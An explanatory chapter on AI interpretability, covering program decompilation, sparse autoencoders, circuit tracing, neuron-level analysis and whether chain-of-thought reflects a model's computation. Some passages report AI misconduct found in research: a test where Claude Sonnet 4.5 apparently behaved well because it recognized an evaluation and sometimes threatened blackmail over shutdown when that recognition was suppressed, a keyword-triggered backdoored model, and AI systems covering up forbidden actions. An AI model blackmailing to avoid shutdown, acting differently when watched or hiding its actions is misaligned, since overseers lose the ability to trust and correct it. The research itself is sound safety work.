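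Nanda and colleagues did this work by hand, and others have since automated parts of it, but so far only small networks trained on formal tasks have been decompiled. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a general method for recovering RASP-like programs from trained transformers. It often produced a short, readable program from small models with the ordinary GPT-2 architecture, trained on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages. It succeeded most clearly on transformers that also gave right answers on inputs longer than any in their training. This makes sense, because a model that has learned a general procedure instead of memorizing cases can apply it to inputs of any length.

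### Designing a network to become code

Another approach is to restrict a network during training so that it can only learn something close to a program. An early version, Transformer Programs (2023), allowed only weights that correspond to a valid program in a language like RASP. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into the *Discrete Transformer*, which can also handle decimal numbers.

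The Discrete Transformer keeps each value as a separate variable, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes many values in the same set of internal numbers. Each attention head may only fetch a variable from one other position, and each arithmetic module normally combines just two variables. Early in training, a head or module can blend several choices, but training gradually sharpens the blend until only one remains.

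Extraction then has three steps. First, a program checks what each head does, for example whether it always fetches the value one position back or the largest value among the last few. Next, a search program looks for a short formula that fits the inputs and outputs of each arithmetic module. Finally, the method works backwards from the output and assembles the pieces it needs into Python code.

For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two inputs is on, the code amounts to:

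```
m = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output = 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous - 0.56 * m
```

The numbers look arbitrary, but multiplying them out gives, apart from small rounding errors:

output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous

This is the XOR function again. Software did this simplification automatically, and without it a reader could easily miss how simple the program is.

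The extracted programs had perfect accuracy, rounded to two decimal places, on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for adding binary numbers, 98% for checking balanced brackets, 67% for a task called div_3, and 2% for a physics task called magnetic. The programs closely approximated five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average. Zhang and colleagues had left out some tasks in advance, such as recognizing palindromes, because the formula search could not express their rules. The success rate therefore applies to tasks that suited the method.

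Program length depended on the network as well as the task. On three tasks the team studied closely, one-layer networks with at most two heads and one arithmetic module gave programs of 22 to 31 lines when they solved the task. With more layers, heads and modules, the programs could exceed 100 lines. One network needed 108 lines to add two numbers because some of its parts duplicated the work of others. Penalizing the use of many variables during training shortened one addition program from 78 lines to 22. A bank that hopes to decompile its network later therefore has a reason to train a small one, or at least to penalize unnecessary parts from the start.

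Zhang and colleagues could also change which program the network learned. When the task was to find the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned a formula with a ReLU. When they removed the arithmetic modules, it learned to use an attention head that fetched the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, so nobody could have determined from the task alone which one a given network used.

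None of these tests guarantees that the code and the network agree on untested inputs. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) proves such agreement for a specially designed network that learns relations in families and graphs. The method calculates bounds on the network's output in each logically distinct case. In one network trained to recognize whether a person has a father, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means yes, so the network computes exactly "there is someone who is this person's father" for families of any size.

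A second step proves that the extracted formula is the one the researchers wanted. In the main experiment, 74 of 100 attempts passed both steps. Some tasks were much harder than others. All ten attempts learned whether one point in a graph can be reached from another in four steps, but only two of ten learned it for six steps. The second step needs the correct formula in advance, and a bank has no such formula for who will repay a loan. The bank could still use the first step to find out what rule a network of this type had learned.

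### Python code for parts of a language model

Nobody has translated a whole language model back into a program, but researchers have written programs for some parts of language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) focuses on attention heads. For each token in a text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw information from. One head might put nearly all the weight on the previous token, and another might favour the subject of the sentence.

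The team recorded these weights while each model processed simple children's stories. They gave a summary to another language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone. It revised the function once after seeing the function's best and worst predictions. The programs for 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared its weights with the head's:

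overlap = sum of the smaller weights ÷ sum of the larger weights

If an attention head puts a weight of 0.7 on the first token and 0.3 on the previous token, and the program puts a weight of 1 on the first, their overlap is the sum of the smaller weights for each token divided by the sum of the larger ones. That is (0.7 + 0) ÷ (1 + 0.3), or 54%. A program can therefore identify the most important token and still get a mediocre score.

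The main text of the paper reports average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, while its appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. Both sets of scores use the best program for each head from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. Programs scored on the heads they were written for averaged only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. The programs fitted BERT, which reads text in both directions, less well than the other three models. A large share of heads in all the models remained below 60%.

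The stronger test was to replace heads with their programs and run the model. The usual measure of damage is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by 16% in the best case, for example from 10 to 11.6. Replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong kind raised it by more than 1,000%, so the model's performance depended on which programs were used.

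However, some heads hardly matter. Many put almost all their weight on the first token of a text, apparently because there is nothing useful for them to fetch. A program for such a head is easy to write, and deleting the head does little harm. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than deleting them until about a quarter had been replaced or deleted. On multiple-choice tests in GPT-2, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results up to about half the heads. Hayes and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of heads could be replaced without a significant loss on these tests, but this overstates how much of the model's useful work the programs explain. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested, which is better evidence that they captured something the models use.

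Even a perfect program for a head would describe only where the head fetches information from. Learned weights would still determine what it fetches and what later layers do with it. Some programs may also depend on learned weights, because the language model that wrote them could use spaCy, a software library whose grammar tools are trained models.

Attempts to read a whole language model directly from its weights have revealed less. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models, one of which had learned to write gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra identified the tampered model in all ten runs when the tampering lasted throughout training and in seven of ten when it came at the end, but it never found the keyword or described its effect. Researchers can fix a fault without a full translation, though. Takehi and colleagues had Astra change 0.016% of the weights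 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. This stopped the model from getting stuck in loops and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Researchers can find more inside language models when they look for single features and circuits instead of a complete program.

### Tasks for which nobody has a program

Most uses of neural networks are closer to recognizing handwriting than to adding numbers. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without seeing any of the images:

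| Digit classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same design as Astra's | 96.7% |

Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, then matched them against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognized 74 to 86% of the zeros and ones but only 17 to 23% of the nines. Guessing would score about 10%, so the rules Astra could write captured something about digits, but far from enough to recognize them all reliably.

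The simple classifier in the second row needs only a few lines of code to compare the image with ten average images and choose the closest. But those ten images contain 7,840 numbers, which come from the training data. As with a network, most of the classifier's information is in the numbers rather than the code.

Astra's low score is partly due to the test's rules. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 up to 50 attempts at a different digit network. After each attempt, Claude received a report on the network's accuracy and which digits it had confused. The three resulting networks scored 88 to 91%. Claude used about half its attempts to measure how its hand-made detectors responded to the images, then built those measurements into the weights. It improved by using information from the data, as training does,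 and the resulting networks combine readable design with measured numbers, as the simple classifier does.

The most extensive study of what a language model can do with weights is WEBench, by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. Its 210 tasks ask a model to build, repair, merge or answer questions about small networks. The model may write programs to analyze the weights, but it may not train anything and may run a network at most 50 times. The tasks do not ask for a translation into code, so they measure understanding of particular points, not of a whole network. Astra passed 83% of 1,461 instances:

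| What determines the right answer | Instances passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and stated statistical assumptions | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. In the other two, Astra had to build an image classifier from only the category names.

In one task from the first group, a network of about 20 units contained six counters, and Astra had to calculate how many steps each output takes to repeat. Astra was allowed to run the network, but a run showed only 1,024 steps, and the answer could exceed ten trillion. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and combined the lengths using a classical theorem about remainders. For example, if one counter repeats every 4 steps and another every 7, both are back at the start after 28.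 Astra solved all 20 instances by exact reasoning, without running the network.

One failure on learned weights was quite different. Astra had to change a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds to recognize ten pairs of similar breeds instead. It averaged the weights of the two breeds in each pair, and all ten attempts failed. If a photograph scores 8 for its own breed, 2 for that breed's partner and 6 for some other category, the average is 5 and the other category wins. Taking the larger of the two breeds' weights for each feature works better, because the features in this network are never negative, so the combined score cannot fall below 8. That rule succeeded on eight of the ten networks. Astra found it without further help after Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani mentioned that the features were never negative, which it could have checked.

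Learned weights can be read. Astra passed 69% of the instances that combined learned weights with unseen data. Its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29 of 30 instances chosen from the tasks where Astra had done worst, compared with Astra's 13. Choosing them this way exaggerates the improvement, but the result shows that nearly all of them were solvable under the rules.

Training alone does not prevent translation, since the modular addition network was trained too. Its task had a short exact procedure, which the network eventually learned, and there were only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to check. For photographs or handwriting, nobody knows a short procedure that works well or can list the inputs that matter. A digit network's weights determine its answer for every possible pattern of pixels, but not which patterns people will write. A decompiler that has only the weights therefore cannot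 determine which details it could leave out to make the code readable.

The bank's credit network falls somewhere between these cases. It has a limited number of inputs, and short rules can sometimes predict defaults about as well as a network can. But the network may have learned a different method that works equally well, just as the two programs found the larger number in different ways. If its engineers search the weights and find no short program, they may have missed one, and they would need a mathematical proof to rule that out.

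## What can be read inside a large language model?

Researchers can search a large language model for *features* and *circuits* instead of translating the whole model into a program. Features are properties of the text that the model represents internally, and circuits are parts of the model that together carry out an identifiable computation. This field is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Most of its results concern one answer to one question, and researchers disagree about whether such results will ever lead to an understanding of a whole model.

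### Why single units seemed unreadable

One natural way to look for features is to examine single units, which is how Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit in 2017. Researchers also repeatedly found units (usually called neurons in this literature) that responded to things with no apparent connection. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

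The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can't give each feature its own neuron, so it stores each one as a direction, a particular mixture of values across many neurons. With more directions than neurons, some of the directions must overlap. Here is how two neurons can store three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
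| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bank | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. If the input contains only a cat, the values are 1 and 0. The check gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for car and bank, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which correctly leaves only cat. If the input contains a cat and a car, their rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the check gives 0.5 for each of them and, after the ReLU, 0 for bank. This is still correct, but the signal is weaker. If the input contains all three features, their rows cancel out and the network stores nothing. Superposition therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

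Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it react to cats, cars and banks, and could not tell what it represented. In a real model, the overlaps can be much smaller. With 4,096 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the table, so the model has room for far more than 4,096 features.

### Separating the features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of values x from one layer of the language model, converts it into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

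f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to make this quantity small over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most strengths to zero. The program also has to keep the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

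The table above shows why the penalty is necessary. The input with a cat and a car gave the values 0.5 and 0.87. Since the three rows add up to zero, two cats, two cars and a bank would give the same values. The rebuilding error is the same for both descriptions, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the correct one. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot determine the underlying factors without some built-in assumption. The assumption behind the penalty is sparsity, meaning that few features are present at a time.

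A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so its features have no names. People, or another language model, look at the passages in which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. Researchers also choose the number of features, so there is no single correct list of a model's features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares this number to a knob that sets the resolution. A larger set of features shows finer distinctions but is harder to understand.

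### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Explaining an answer requires knowing both the features and how they affect each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their test sentences was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorized a similar sentence during training.

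The method, *circuit tracing*, has five steps:

1. The researchers train a *replacement model*. It has 30 million features, which do the work of the original's ordinary layers of neurons. Training resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but the features have to reproduce what the layers compute instead of rebuilding a list of values.
2. For the sentence under study, they add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention pattern, which determines where each position fetches information from. The result gives exactly the original's output on this one sentence.
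3. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention pattern fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum, so each contribution is a strength times a connection. A "Texas" feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to an "Austin" feature would contribute 0.6. The features and their contributions form the *attribution graph*.
4. The program deletes the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output. People then label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.
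5. The researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for the Dallas sentence contained the two steps. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and the two groups together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku was therefore reasoning in two steps and using an association at the same time.

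Tests on the original model supported this account:

| Change to the features | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "name a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The California features came from a separate run on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features gives the best evidence for the intermediate step, since a model that had only memorized "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Some of the team's other measurements are weaker because the technique holds the early layers at the altered values, so effects there match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

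They also found a case of planning. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

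Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper's examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nobody can interpret the correction terms. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Hayes and colleagues tried to describe attention patterns with Python programs. The labels are also simplified. One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question.

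A trained person can usually grasp the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, but testing takes more time. At that rate, one person would need five to ten working years to audit 10,000 loan decisions, and might learn little from about three-quarters of the graphs.

### Training a model with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

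For each of a set of simple tasks, they then deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed those parts.

One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type. A programmer would probably solve the problem in a similar way.

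For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading models have many thousands of times as many. The team also trained *bridges*, which convert between the internal values of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. These could let researchers study the ordinary model through the sparse one, although their findings would apply only as far as the two models matched.

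A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found in tests that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A network written by hand, such as Astra's Breakout network, would also have weights like these, but here they came from training.

### Words that a model could say

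In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding which words a set of internal values makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The method, called the *Jacobian lens* after the mathematical term for a table of slopes, doesn't need a list of features.

Let h be the list of values that the model holds for one token after a given layer. A small change in h alters the values in the final layer, for this token and for later ones. The program measures these slopes on 1,000 texts and averages them:

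J = average of (change in the final values ÷ small change in h)

The product J × h estimates what h would contribute to the final layer in a typical text. The model's last step, which turns final-layer values into a probability for each word, then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what h generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses h in one particular sentence. But if some values favour a word in half of all texts and discourage it equally in the other half, their average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the texts add a lot of noise to the average, and that an improved version that mostly discards these positions reveals intermediate steps more reliably. Both versions still only approximate the rest of the model, because they treat it as one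 weighted sum.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example much like the Dallas question. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. Partway through the layers, "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for four prompts about France. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so the model used the same representation of the country for all four.

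Anthropic estimates that these readable patterns represent a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed the patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps dropped to nearly zero. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Evidently the model also stored the passage's language somewhere the lens did not read.

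The lens also misses concepts that the model cannot express in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

Even so, the lens has exposed things that a model's text did not. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the email of an executive who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

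*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a language model's internal values in sentences instead of single words. One copy of the model turns a list of these values into a description, and a second copy has to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. The descriptions have included a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. A bank that let a language model read loan applications could look for such inferences in the descriptions. To find out whether they affected the decision, it would still have to change or remove them and rerun it.

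This training does not directly reward a description for being true. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the describing model can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of the internal values led to which phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and other users would have to do the same.

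### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models rest on the belief that individual neurons can't be usefully interpreted. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

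Cammarata's main evidence concerns InceptionV1, the network with the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition predicts.

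Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about neurons in language models to how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

The essay's most quoted figure comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately:

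| Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the willingness to count related things as one job has also grown. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that its figure depends on the threshold for weak responses and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Few people would object to calling that one job, but in harder cases the answer could depend on how generous the judge is.

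In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. Each neuron adds a single fixed direction, multiplied by the neuron's current value, and the Jacobian lens can turn that direction into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

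One of their examples, from the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if judged only by its inputs, even though its output is the same in both cases. An automatic description based on the inputs did not mention "John". The old impression that neurons are chaotic may have come partly from studying only their inputs.

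*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the values in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. A description as vague as "place names in the western United States" would do well for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong responses token by token, which reversed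 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

The 2.9% result came from one model, so a group that posts as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for a single token. In all four families of ordinary models, the share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, for instance, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number still rose:

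| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The group also found that Goodfire's own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, if the count includes a set of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched.

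These findings are compatible with Cammarata's, because every neuron could have a clear function even if the model uses 286,000 of them to choose one token. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the descriptions for one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would take a person 33 days without sleep, and they would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another.

Circuits made of neurons can be much smaller if they only have to explain one kind of answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders. They repeated the task with cities, states and capitals, using the model's own neurons. If that holds for harder tasks, researchers could explain the original model directly, without a replacement model and its correction terms.

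Other researchers are less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods would work on leading models with unpublished architectures, and adds that the field set out to explain new and harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

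The inneratom-ai group plans a labelling study to check the 90% figure. Until someone outside Goodfire does one, the figure is best taken as an informed estimate that most neurons are far less mixed than people believed in 2023.

### Is a full understanding worth pursuing?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the urgency of understanding AI systems in a 2025 essay. He called the general ignorance of how they work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and argued that researchers might be able to overcome it before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

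Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied a few weeks later with *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argued that a decade of work had produced little of practical use, and that a model of about a terabyte probably cannot be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Kording and Lillicrap had raised the same doubt about compressing image networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, studying a model's overall behaviour and broad patterns in its internal values, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following single molecules.

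The count of 286,000 neurons supports their point about compression. Cammarata answers that AI agents can now run the experiments in bulk, which no human team could. This would make a complete catalogue of neurons feasible, but people would read only summaries written by the kind of system they were trying to check.

Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small transformer adds numbers, drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties, and his team at Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses a concrete safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and recommend new or complicated ones only when these fail. The main example in Nanda's talk about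 the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested, in which adding a fixed direction to the model's internal values worked better than more complex methods.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) follows this pattern by testing neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. By Nanda's standard, a team that has labels should use the classifier. Neurons did help to show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a score alone would not have shown this.

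Critics think such standards will deprive basic research of support. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a fair point about science in general, but it is weaker as advice to a safety team that expects powerful systems within a few years.

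Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Lindsey also expects models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers would have to look inside the models to find it.

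Partial methods work fairly well for investigating incidents. If an investigator suspects that a feature caused an incident, they can suppress it, rerun the model and see whether the behaviour stops, even if they don't understand most of the model. Declaring a model safe is harder, because the danger may be in a part that nobody has read. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method would very probably miss important computations of this kind, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

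## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A user can ask a language model how it reached an answer instead of looking inside it. The reply often looks like the step-by-step logic that people want from a neural network. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared one such reply with the model's internal computation. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95.

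The attribution graph contained two paths that ran side by side:

| Path | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone. The nearest numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is much closer. The figures 57 and 92 are the researchers' rough labels for features that respond to a range of numbers, so they don't match the exact sum.

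The last-digit path relies on a memorized addition table for single digits. The feature for "6 plus 9" also helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the model uses this table.

When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation to training. The model learned to add through corrections to its weights that made its sums more accurate, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, so its explanation need not match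 its method.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer could not have influenced that answer. A *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes before its answer. Because the model takes this text as input when it continues, the text can be part of the computation that produces the answer.

### When a model has to write out its steps

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. A layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. To perform more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next pass.

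Suppose someone rearranges five cups 100 times, and the model must name the final arrangement. The order of the moves matters, so the obvious method is to work out the arrangement after each move. If someone instead moves the minute hand of a clock forward 100 times, the order does not matter, so the model can add all the moves at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing out steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. Earlier research had shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, even if the layers get wider as the problem gets longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results put such transformers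 inside this class.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on the number of written steps:

| Steps the model may write | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| About the logarithm of the input's length (10 steps for 1,000 moves) | At most slightly more than with none |
| In proportion to the length | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, such as the cups |
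| Up to a fixed power of the length, such as its square | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that the second row goes beyond a single pass depends on Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption that some problems in the class NC¹ are outside TC⁰. NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows circuits whose number of layers grows slowly with the length of the problem. The assumption means that a little extra depth can sometimes solve problems that extra width alone cannot. This is a standard conjecture in complexity theory, which they do not prove. Their constructions also use a slightly idealized transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

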